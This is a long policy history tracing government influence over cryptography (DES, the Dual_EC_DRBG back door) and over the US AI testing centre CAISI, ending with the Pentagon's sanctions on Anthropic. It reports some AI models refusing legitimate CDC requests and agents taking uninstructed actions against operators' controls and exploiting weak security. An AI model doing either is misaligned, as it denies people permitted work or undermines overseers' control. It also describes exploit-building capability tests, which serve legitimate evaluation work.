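The export rules outlasted the arguments over grants and patents. In May 1978 the Justice Department advised the White House that the rules were unconstitutional where they required permission to publish privately developed cryptographic ideas. The NSA's lawyers disagreed, and the Justice Department's opinion stayed inside the government until a House subcommittee released it in 1980. The study group's public members still had no copy in mid-September of that year.

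Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued the government in 1995 after the State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. In 1996 Marilyn Hall Patel, a federal judge in California, ruled that source code, the human-readable text of a program, is speech, and that the licensing scheme unlawfully restrained it. The government moved most encryption software to the Commerce Department's rules, and she ruled against those as well.

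In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld her decision by two votes to one. The majority found that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, without firm deadlines or proper court review. But the full court then agreed to rehear the case, which withdrew the panel's opinion. The government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before any rehearing. The case ended in 2003, after officials said they would not enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein's work.

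Bernstein therefore got most of what he wanted but no binding appellate precedent. The panel had also stressed that its reasoning did not cover all software, so the case does not settle whether a trained AI model counts as speech. The US government applied export law to such a model in 2026.

### A shorter key and a stronger cipher

Meanwhile, the NSA had begun to influence public cryptography less openly, through a government standard. In the early 1970s the National Bureau of Standards, which later became NIST, wanted one cipher to protect unclassified government data. It chose an IBM design and asked the NSA to evaluate it. The resulting Data Encryption Standard (DES) became official in 1977 and spread through the banking industry.

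The agency was divided over whether to help. One side wanted to keep foreign codes readable, and the other argued that securing the country's own communications mattered more. DES reflects both influences. The NSA asked IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key has 1/256 as many possible values as a 64-bit key and 256 times as many as a 48-bit one. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. At the same speed, a similar search would have taken about 13 minutes for a 48-bit key and more than a year and a half for a 64-bit one.

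But the internal design of DES was stronger than outsiders could have known. DES scrambles data with substitution tables called S-boxes. Nobody explained how the designers had chosen them, so critics suspected a secret trapdoor. In 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, an attack that encrypts pairs of slightly different messages and infers the key from how the differences spread. DES resisted it unusually well. Don Coppersmith of IBM explained in 1994 that his team had known of the attack in 1974, had designed the S-boxes to withstand it, and had kept silent after discussions with the NSA. A fuller release of the agency's history confirms that the NSA helped IBM strengthen the S-boxes.

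The critics were right about the key and wrong about the S-boxes, but they had no way to know which suspicion was correct. Official statements did not help them. The Senate committee reported in 1978 that the NSA had convinced IBM to accept a shorter key, yet concluded that the agency had not tampered with the design "in any way". Inman said in 1979 that the charge of weakening DES was "totally false". In January 2009, *Another Recently Released NSA Document* (Schneier, 2009) drew attention to a heavily redacted version of the agency's history. The request for a 48-bit key became public later that year, about 34 years after the Bureau had published the proposed cipher.

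### The back door in Dual_EC_DRBG

The NSA's part in a later standard was much harder to defend. Computers make encryption keys from unpredictable numbers, which they produce with a generator. The generator starts from a secret number, called its state, and updates the state after each output. Anyone who learns the state can predict every later output and therefore the keys made from it. In June 2006 NIST published a standard with four such generators, one of which, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA.

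It uses an elliptic curve, a set of points that can be added together by a fixed rule. Multiplying a point Q by a whole number s means adding Q to itself s times, which is easy. Working out s from Q and s·Q is practically impossible when the numbers are large enough. The standard fixed two points, P and Q. Leaving out optional extra inputs, each round works as follows:

- The next state is the x-coordinate of s·P.
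- The output is the x-coordinate of s·Q, with 16 of its 256 bits removed.

Suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number d such that P = d·Q. That person can reconstruct the point s·Q from an output and multiply it by d. Since d·(s·Q) = s·(d·Q) = s·P, the result gives the generator's next state without the attacker needing to learn s. For example, if d is 5 and s is 7, the attacker multiplies 7Q by 5 to get 35Q, which is the same point as 7P. The 16 missing bits leave at most 65,536 possibilities to try, and a little more output shows which one is right.

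Such a number d exists for any two points of this kind. Finding it from P and Q alone is infeasible, but someone who picks d first and uses it to calculate one point from the other already knows it. The designers could have removed the suspicion that they knew d by deriving the points through a public procedure that left them no choice over the result. The standard described how users could generate their own points, but products that needed government certification had to use the ones supplied.

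Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, presented the problem at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They substituted points for which they knew d and recovered the generator's state from 32 bytes of output. They said explicitly that they were not accusing anyone of planting a back door. NIST left the generator in the standard, but many cryptographers assumed that nobody would use it because it was also slow and slightly biased.

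In September 2013 the New York Times, the Guardian and ProPublica reported on documents from former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. A budget request described efforts to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption and to influence standards. According to the Times, internal memos indicated that the NSA had written the 2006 generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, and had eventually become the standard's "sole editor". NIST advised against using the generator within days, proposed removing it in April 2014 and published the revised standard without it in June 2015. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the security company RSA had accepted $10 million from the NSA to make the generator the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

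Nobody outside the NSA has shown that it holds d, and the newspapers quoted the memos without printing them. By the standard of evidence used for other cases, a back door is proven to have been possible, and the NSA's intention is a strong inference from press reports. Michael Wertheimer, a former NSA research director, wrote in 2015 that the agency should have stopped supporting the algorithm as soon as the flaw became public, but he did not admit that the flaw was deliberate.

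The harm extended beyond the people the NSA wanted to watch. In December 2015 Juniper Networks, a maker of network equipment, announced that it had found unauthorised code in its firewalls. Juniper had used Dual_EC_DRBG with its own point Q. Researchers found that an intruder had replaced that point in 2012, probably with one whose secret number the intruder knew.

### What NIST's reviewers recommended

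NIST asked its outside advisory board, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, to examine how it made cryptographic standards. The committee consulted seven experts, including Rivest, and reported in July 2014. It recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers, involve academic and industrial experts more closely, and develop its standards openly enough for outsiders to follow each decision. The committee said NIST could still ask the NSA for advice but had to be able to assess and reject it. It also told NIST to review its obligations to work with the NSA, some of which were set by law, and to seek changes if they prevented it from producing the best standards on its own.

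These recommendations were meant to address NIST's dependence on the NSA. Even if its staff are honest, a standards body with too few experts of its own cannot recognise bad advice from the agency that employs most of the experts in the field. NIST adopted much of what was recommended in a formal statement of its procedures in 2016, but the law still requires it to consult the NSA.

### How long exposure took

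| Action | What became public | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Meyer's letter, July 1977 | His employer | About three months |
| Secrecy order on Davida, April 1978 | The order itself | Weeks |
| DES key, by 1975 | NSA's persuasion of IBM | About three years |
| DES key, by 1975 | NSA's request for 48 bits | About 34 years |
| Dual_EC_DRBG, June 2006 | Possible back door | 14 months |
| Dual_EC_DRBG, June 2006 | Documents on NSA's role | About seven years |

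Open pressure became public quickly because its targets had to know about it and could complain. Researchers found the flaw in Dual_EC_DRBG almost as quickly because the standard was public, but evidence that the flaw was deliberate emerged only with the large Snowden leak. Without that leak, the delay might have been decades. These figures come only from cases that someone eventually exposed, so they probably understate how long covert interference usually stays hidden.

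### How far the comparison with AI safety goes

The cryptographers of the 1970s resembled today's AI safety researchers. They were a small group working on a technology that a powerful agency also wanted, and the agency's fears were sincere and partly justified. They depended on grants, conferences and their employers' willingness to defend them. NIST trusted the NSA's expertise too much in 2006, and NIST's small AI testing centre, CAISI, could come to rely on an intelligence agency in the same way.

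The cryptographers' independence is much harder to reproduce in AI safety research. Diffie and Hellman needed no costly computers and no company's permission, and once an idea was in print the government could not take it back. MIT received 7,000 requests for the report describing RSA. Much of today's safety research needs expensive computing or a developer's cooperation, so a government can stop a project by pressuring one company instead of publicly confronting a university.

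Anyone with the necessary mathematics could also check cryptographic results. Shumow and Ferguson found the flaw using only the published standard. A scientist without clearance cannot check a classified test of an AI model this way. The comparison holds better for research on models with public weights, because other teams can run the same experiment.

Voluntary review would also be harder to transfer to AI safety. Wallerstein said it worked smoothly because of conditions peculiar to cryptography: a few dozen researchers, fewer than 100 papers a year, a technically expert agency and very few dangerous results. More than ten times as many people work on AI safety, and no single agency has comparable expertise in all the subjects they study. A narrower scheme might still suit the few papers that give detailed instructions for a biological or cyber attack, provided authors could appeal to reviewers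 outside the agency, as the cryptographers could.

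## The US government's AI testing centre, from public reports to classified tests

CAISI belongs to NIST, the agency that published the NSA's flawed random-number generator in 2006. The Biden administration founded the centre as the AI Safety Institute, and within about a year the institute was publishing detailed results of tests it had run on American models before their release. In November 2026 the centre was still testing models, but it had no permanent director, its recent published reports on individual models concerned Chinese ones, and White House and security officials had taken over much of the government's policy on dangerous AI. Official documents and press reports establish most of these changes, but the evidence on who wanted them and why is much weaker.

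### Founding and first reports

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI directed NIST to write guidelines for testing advanced models, and the Commerce Department announced the institute days later. In its 2024 strategy, the institute committed to advancing the science of AI safety, spreading good practice and helping other institutions coordinate. No statute created it, so a later president could change its name, mission or leadership without asking Congress.

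The companies' cooperation was voluntary as well. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute and its British counterpart, UK AISI, jointly tested an upgraded Claude model and then OpenAI's o1. UK AISI lists the o1 report under 18 December 2024. The two institutes described their methods, the abilities they tested, including biological knowledge and hacking skills, and how each model compared with earlier ones, so outside scientists could judge the methods as well as the scores.

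### Threatened dismissals and a new mission in 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The institute survived without the order that had given it its purpose, and its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February. Later that month Axios and other outlets reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss up to about 500 probationary employees. New federal employees have little protection against dismissal while on probation, so the institute, which was little more than a year old, was unusually exposed. The reports relied on unnamed sources, and NIST did not make cuts on that scale at the time. The administration was dismissing probationary staff across the government, so there is no good reason to think that anyone targeted the institute because of its subject.

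In March, Wired reported a change aimed more directly at the institute's work. NIST had sent a revised cooperation agreement to the companies, universities and non-profit groups in the institute's research consortium. It had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, and it asked them to give priority to reducing "ideological bias". Because Wired was describing a document, its report is better evidence than an anonymous account of what officials intended. The revision did not forbid safety research, but it showed research partners which subjects the government now valued, and a university group hoping for further cooperation had a reason to follow those priorities.

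The renaming came in June 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presented the new body as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". According to *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, published by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), the department complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. But it also said the centre would ensure that commercial AI systems remained secure to "our national security standards".

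The centre's current mission statement, on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, keeps most of the 2025 wording. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads "unclassified evaluations" of AI abilities that might threaten national security. It should focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also checks foreign systems for back doors, represents American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, and works for US dominance of international standards.

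Two parts of this mission could affect safety research. Much of that research looks for dangers that nobody has yet demonstrated, so the word "demonstrable" could exclude it, though the word can also be read as a sensible demand for evidence. The duty to oppose foreign regulation gives the centre a conflict of interest, because if it found a serious danger in an American model, the regulators it is supposed to resist could cite the finding.

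A presentation of 27 March 2026 from NIST (2026), given to the same outside advisory board that had reviewed its cryptographic standards in 2014, went further in the same direction. It listed five focus areas for CAISI: adoption of AI across the US economy, adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection of American AI from adversaries. The list shows what the centre's managers wanted to emphasise, but it is weak evidence of what technical staff do day to day. By the standard set out at the start, these were open changes of priority by an elected government, and they had not yet stopped the centre from publishing.

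### Departures and instructions in 2026

The centre has changed directors repeatedly since April 2026. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, within days of his appointment, and Chris Fall took over. Fall resigned after a few months, according to the Associated Press, which gave no reason, and the timing alone does not establish one. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

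Around the time of Burns's removal, Lutnick reportedly invited two White House officials to help manage the centre. They were Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The invitation became public only six months later, in October. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) attributes the account to the news site The Information, which cited a senior Commerce Department official. If the account is right, the Commerce Secretary himself gave the White House a share of control over his department's testers.

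In May the administration withdrew the announcement of the centre's new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026), which records part of the announcement, reports that the agreements covered joint research and testing before and after release. They built on older partnerships that the centre had renegotiated to follow Lutnick's directives. Transformer reported that the Commerce Department had removed the relevant section of its website without explanation. The Wall Street Journal, in the article carried by the Hindustan Times, reported that White House officials had given the instruction to remove it.

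Only insiders can confirm who ordered the deletion, though anyone with an old copy of the page can confirm that it happened. Deleting the page would have done little to conceal the agreements, because Microsoft had published its own account, *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, and the trade press had described all three. Neither report of the deletion says that the agreements lapsed.

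The request to stop publishing model assessments followed in June. The Journal's sources said Cairncross and other officials asked for a halt while the government carried out the president's new executive order, which suggests the halt was meant to be temporary. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross and said the whole administration was working closely together, but she did not address the halt in the reply the Journal printed. If Cairncross was already helping to manage the centre, the request came from one of its supervisors, although his authority was informal.

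The second renaming, to CAISSI, is simpler to explain than the first, because President Trump had ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) describes the order as part of an attempt to improve the technology's poor public image. Since the order applied to the whole executive branch, this renaming is hardly evidence about the centre's work.

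In October The Information reported that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said they were moving because poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where AI decisions were made. In November two former officials told the Associated Press about an informal reporting line. They wanted anonymity to protect current staff.

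The two accounts agree on a new reporting line even though one source defended closer control and the others feared reprisals, so the new line is quite likely. They differ about its form. This matters because a formal transfer produces an order that Congress can request, while an informal arrangement may leave nothing to review.

| Date | Event | Evidence for the event | Evidence for the motive |
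|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Founding | Official | Official |
| February 2025 | Threatened dismissals | Press, unnamed sources | Government-wide cuts |
| March 2025 | "AI safety" dropped from partner agreement | Press account of a document | Inferred |
| June 2025 | Renaming as CAISI | Official | Official statement |
| April 2026 | Burns removed | Press, several outlets | Officials' inference |
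| May 2026 | Testing announcement deleted | Press, checkable against old copies | None given |
| June 2026 | Request to stop publishing | Press, unnamed sources | Unnamed sources |
| By November 2026 | Burns's successor resigned | Press | None given |
| Autumn 2026 | Renaming as CAISSI | Official | Order on vocabulary |
| October to November 2026 | Closer White House control | Press, unnamed sources | A White House official's account |

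The centre's small budget made all these changes harder to resist. Transformer put its 2026 funding at about $15 million, made up of its annual $10 million and part of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. Its British counterpart still had almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. The centre kept respected people. Paul Christiano, whose appointment NIST staff had reportedly resisted, was still its head of AI safety in July. But no law defined the centre's responsibilities, though bills in Congress would, and no company or agency had to act on its findings.

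### Executive Order 14409 and the classified benchmarks

Officials halted publication while implementing Executive Order 14409, which gave the classified cyber benchmarks to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. Officials can classify the tasks, the scores, or the score at which they treat a model as dangerous, and each of these has a different value to an attacker.

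The choice of agencies was a setback for CAISI. Its mission gives it the lead only on unclassified evaluations, so leading a classified process falls outside its role. It could still take part, because its agreements with companies allow testing in classified settings. Some administration officials complained to the Journal that the order assigned a new group work that the centre was already doing.

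National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which the White House published in the same week, also suggests a shift towards the security agencies. According to the Journal, the memorandum's section on AI threats mentions security officials but not CAISI. As a civilian body, the centre had been able to share findings with the public and other researchers. Analysts told the newspaper that this was unlikely to continue if the security agencies gained more control.

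The reported halt to publishing was a separate decision that officials made while carrying out the order, and they could reverse it without changing the order. Neither the order's division of labour nor the centre's absence from one section of a memorandum bans publishing.

In August the administration announced a framework for testing frontier models before deployment but did not publish the text. Although the June documents had excluded the centre, Transformer reported in July that CAISI was expected to play a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards then under discussion, and Reuters described it in October as having a role in the framework. Until the text is public, outside researchers cannot tell which models the framework covers, what result would count as dangerous, or who could ask a company to delay a release.

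### The Super Intelligence Force

Coordination of AI policy then moved again. President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Clayton's office oversees the country's intelligence agencies. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. None of the four comes from the Commerce Department. The Force reports to the president and his chief of staff.

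*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes the force's first official meeting on 15 October. The members adopted a charter, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. They also agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual uses, and "model control and accountability". According to a White House account of the meeting, they discussed no new laws or rules.

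Michael's task is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). Clayton and Cairncross lead a group on the voluntary accord that AI executives signed in September. The signatories promised to work with independent auditors to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. The deadline for hiring the auditors is 31 December 2026.

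The Force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate correction. But the Associated Press noted in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies' promises. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asked what role government testing would play if companies were also encouraged to evaluate themselves or hire their own evaluators. The accord gives officials an easy reason to leave the centre small, but it does not make CAISSI redundant, because an auditor paid by a company has different incentives from a public tester.

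Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, objected to the appointments of Clayton and Michael. He thought choosing them showed that the administration was framing model safety as a national security matter requiring executive discretion and secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Ferguson's place in the leadership partly answers this objection, because the Federal Trade Commission protects consumers. Trump also said that the Force would deal with consumers and public-interest groups, but neither this nor Ferguson's role requires the Force to publish test results.

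### What the centre still published

The centre did not stop publishing entirely. On 17 July, about six weeks after the president signed the order, CAISI (2026) released its assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.2 has open weights, meaning that anyone can download the learned numbers that make up the model and run it. CAISI ran the model on its own servers and needed no company's permission.

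The full *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is 21 pages long and includes results for named American models. One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser. The tester gives the model a vulnerable version of the engine and the patch that fixed it, and the model tries to build the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 38.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. CAISI ran the American models with their outer safeguards switched off.

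This report shows what an independent public tester can contribute. Z.ai had claimed that its model's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but the model scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had built. CAISI also disclosed facts that weaken confidence in its own numbers, which helps readers decide how far to trust them. For instance, scores on the mathematics tests fell by 5 to 10% without a special prompt from the developer.

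On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI published a second assessment, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It covered a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. The institutes had the model attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one attempt out of ten. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps. The text of the report did not name these models, although the GLM-5.2 report had named its American comparison models.

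Because both reports are public, readers can also compare them. GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score is 21.4% in the first and 24% in the second. The difference is small and may come from the test setup, but outside scientists can see it and ask about it, which they couldn't do if the scores were classified.

The centre also continued to publish guidance. On 16 October it issued ten voluntary practices with the NSA and CISA for companies whose AI agents (systems that carry out tasks without constant human direction) act against their instructions during training or testing. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies defined a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, which targets a computer system, a control incident originates with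 the AI system. The agencies advised companies to expect that agents will often find and exploit badly configured security. They recommended drills and outside auditors, and asked companies to resume work only when their leaders were satisfied with the safeguards.

This counts as AI safety guidance because it deals with loss of control, one of the field's central concerns. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the guidance drew on the centre's experience of testing frontier models and their safeguards, and that members of a NIST consortium had commented on it. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that more than 400 people joined an earlier workshop on managing AI incidents. These activities suggest that the administration is not determined to end safety work.

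### What outside researchers lost

The clearest loss was the kind of public report that the institute had issued on o1, a detailed assessment of a new American model by a government tester with privileged access. That loss began before the June halt, though the halt made it look sudden. After its first renaming, the centre published reports on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025 and 2026, followed by reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. NIST's list of AI updates, which runs to the October guidance, includes no comparable report on an American model for 2026.

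The public now sees test results for American models mainly in comparisons with Chinese models. These comparisons are useful for learning, for example, that GPT-5.5 finds more software flaws than GLM-5.2, but they can't show whether a new American model behaved differently when it detected a test, which of its safeguards failed, or whether the developer repaired them.

Developers' documents provide only some of the missing information. Transformer found that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI but none by CAISI. CAISI may have found less because it has fewer staff, or it may have found problems that nobody disclosed. Outsiders cannot tell which, so they cannot judge whether CAISI needs more money, more freedom or better methods.

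Missing detail is a particular problem in tests of AI agents. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies such tests, told the Associated Press that checking only an agent's final answer can hide serious mistakes. An agent may book the right flight but do something harmful along the way, so an evaluator has to examine every step. Even a published score would therefore be a poor substitute for records of what the agent did. If government testers can publish neither, other researchers have to discover the same failures again.

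Meanwhile, the Journal reported in June that CAISI was still evaluating models and coordinating with other agencies, and two sources told Transformer the same in July. Officials and companies could presumably still learn from the results. But the centre seems to have had little influence on that summer's main decisions. Its staff apparently tested an Anthropic model days before the government's June order led the company to withdraw it, and Transformer concluded that the evaluations had hardly affected the outcome.

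### The case for secrecy

The strongest reason to classify test results is that they can help attackers. Criminals who read that a model can break into a certain kind of network have a reason to acquire it, and if the report also describes how testers defeated the model's safeguards, they can use the same methods. The danger is greatest after a weakness is found and before it is fixed. Testers who have removed a model's safeguards may also learn of attack methods that no outsider has found yet.

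Security agencies also have knowledge that a civilian tester lacks. The NSA sees how foreign hackers operate and knows which software flaws they exploit. It can use that knowledge to design more realistic tests, but it could not publish them without revealing what it knows. The NSA's help with the S-boxes in DES, an encryption standard, is an earlier case of the agency applying knowledge that civilians lacked.

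Secrecy can make tests more accurate. If the tasks are public, they may end up in the training data for companies' next models, and a high score may then reflect memorisation rather than ability. Companies may also share more with a government that promises confidentiality.

CAISI's own practice shows that it can publish test results without leaking the tasks. In its GLM-5.2 assessment, it used private tests of software engineering and of resistance to hijacking, described how they worked, and published the scores without the tasks. It also reported how often models complied with dangerous biological requests without printing the requests.

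The argument about attackers is harder to reconcile with what the government chose to release. The July reports said that GLM-5.2 would help to develop cyberattacks and that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from trying to. A criminal can keep a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 that its developer cannot fix, whereas a company that sells access to a closed model can change its safeguards for every user at once. On grounds of misuse alone, findings about open models should often be more sensitive than findings about closed ones.

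This pattern has innocent explanations. Testing a downloadable model involves no confidential agreement, and the strongest American models are more dangerous than their Chinese rivals, so details about them may deserve more protection. These reasons could justify withholding attack methods and delaying publication until a developer has fixed a flaw. They are much weaker reasons for withholding summary scores on released models, since CAISI published several such scores in July. They would justify hiding the rules of the August framework only if the rules themselves disclosed a weakness.

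Requiring a clearance would also exclude most foreign scientists and many at American universities. The NSA might well produce better cyber tests than CAISI, but outsiders would have to trust its description of them, as they once had to trust official statements about DES.

### Suppression or a contest between officials

The record supports both descriptions, but the contest for influence is better documented than any plan to suppress research. The Journal reported that Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had won greater weight for security in model testing. Other officials resented Cairncross's influence. David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, warned that overzealous testing could slow the industry, whoever ran the tests. Transformer reported the same competition for influence in the decisions about Anthropic's models.

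This rivalry explains much of what happened to the centre. Taking over the centre's public work would have strengthened Cairncross, and moving its leaders to the White House would have removed them from a rival department. But Burns's removal reportedly had more to do with the administration's feud with Anthropic, and Lutnick's reported invitation to the White House looks more like cooperation than a bureaucratic defeat.

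The claim that this was suppression rests mainly on the June request. If the Journal's sources are right, officials stopped a scientific body from publishing, though they had not questioned the quality of its work. That fits the federal definition of interference unless security justified the halt. A brief pause to decide what was safe to publish could have been reasonable, but the justification weakened as months passed without a public explanation. Members of Congress began to ask for one in August.

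There is no evidence that anyone changed a test result or ordered the centre to hide a particular danger. A deliberate effort to keep the public ignorant of AI risks is also hard to reconcile with the October guidance, in which the government warned that agents will often find ways round their controls. Political capture remains possible, because the centre now publishes mostly what suits an administration competing with China. Those reports found American models ahead, but outside teams can check that finding by running GLM-5.2 themselves, so it would be a poor choice for anyone wanting to fake a result.

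OpenAI's support for the centre is also consistent with a contest over testing. In June the company called for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities, and its chief global affairs officer praised the unit's testing. OpenAI may have valued competent testers, but it also had reason to prefer a small civilian office that relied on its cooperation to security agencies that might delay its products. Few people inside the government defended the public's interest in seeing the test results, since Cairncross's side wanted more control over testing and Sacks wanted less of it.

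## The Pentagon's sanctions on Anthropic over limits on military use

The feud that reportedly led to CAISI losing a director who had worked at Anthropic began as a contract dispute. In early 2026 the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, and the government responded with sanctions that went far beyond ending the contract. A federal court in California ruled the sanctions illegal in August, but an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel sanction in September. The dispute was about the terms on which a company sells its models, so it affects safety research only indirectly. Developers who saw Anthropic punished may place fewer restrictions on their own models, or publish less about the models' dangers.

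### Two excluded uses and an ultimatum

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the facts, most of which neither side disputes. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These two limits were purely contractual, as Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing them.

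In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, he argued that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law does not address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording in every contract for AI services.

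Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Otherwise the department would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency. Hegseth also threatened nearly the opposite, to declare Anthropic essential to national security under the Defense Production Act and compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei answered publicly on 26 February that the company could not "in good conscience" agree.

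The next day, President Trump posted on social media an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that relied on it six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and wrote that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have stopped an aircraft maker with a military contract from using Claude to answer airline customers' emails. The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies began to remove Claude within days.

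### What a supply chain designation does

A supply chain designation lets the government exclude a supplier whose products might compromise its systems. The department designated Anthropic under two laws, and the difference between them largely explains why each side won in one court.

Congress passed the older law, section 3252 of Title 10, which governs the armed forces, in 2010 because it worried that suppliers in a global industry might slip counterfeit parts or malicious code into military systems. The law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The department's 2012 instructions named foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements" as the sources of that risk.

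The newer law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Both laws require the department to find that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The 2018 law also allows shorter procedures in urgent cases.

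The formal designations were narrower than Hegseth's post. They excluded Anthropic from the department's systems and stopped contractors from using Claude in their work for the department, but not in work for other customers. The department gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude. The reputational damage extended beyond this formal scope because the label had been designed for hostile suppliers. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about being associated with it. The company estimated that the full set of sanctions would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars of its total 2026 revenue. These are a litigant's own estimates, but the government did not rebut them.

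### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The government's main argument rests on democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can investigate a department, but neither can dismiss the head of a private company. On this view, if an elected government and its lawyers judge a military operation lawful, a software supplier should not be able to forbid it. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank allied with Trump, wrote that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but cannot expect to become part of military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

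The department also worried that Anthropic, which it relied on for new versions of the model, might train its own moral judgements into one of them without saying so. Commanders who build their plans around a model need to know that it will work, and nobody can fully inspect how a large model reaches its answers. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said in a court declaration that at a meeting in December 2025 the company had proposed an exceptions process in which the department would call Anthropic in real time for permission to cross one of the company's limits. If his account is right, the process would have been hard to use in combat.

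His other examples are weaker. Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the CDC was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, but Amodei then told the department that the company had no objection.

Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions. It argued that a developer knows where its product is likely to fail and may refuse to sell it for those uses, much as an engine maker may refuse to certify an engine for a particular aircraft. It also argued that the government could have bought from someone else without punishing Anthropic.

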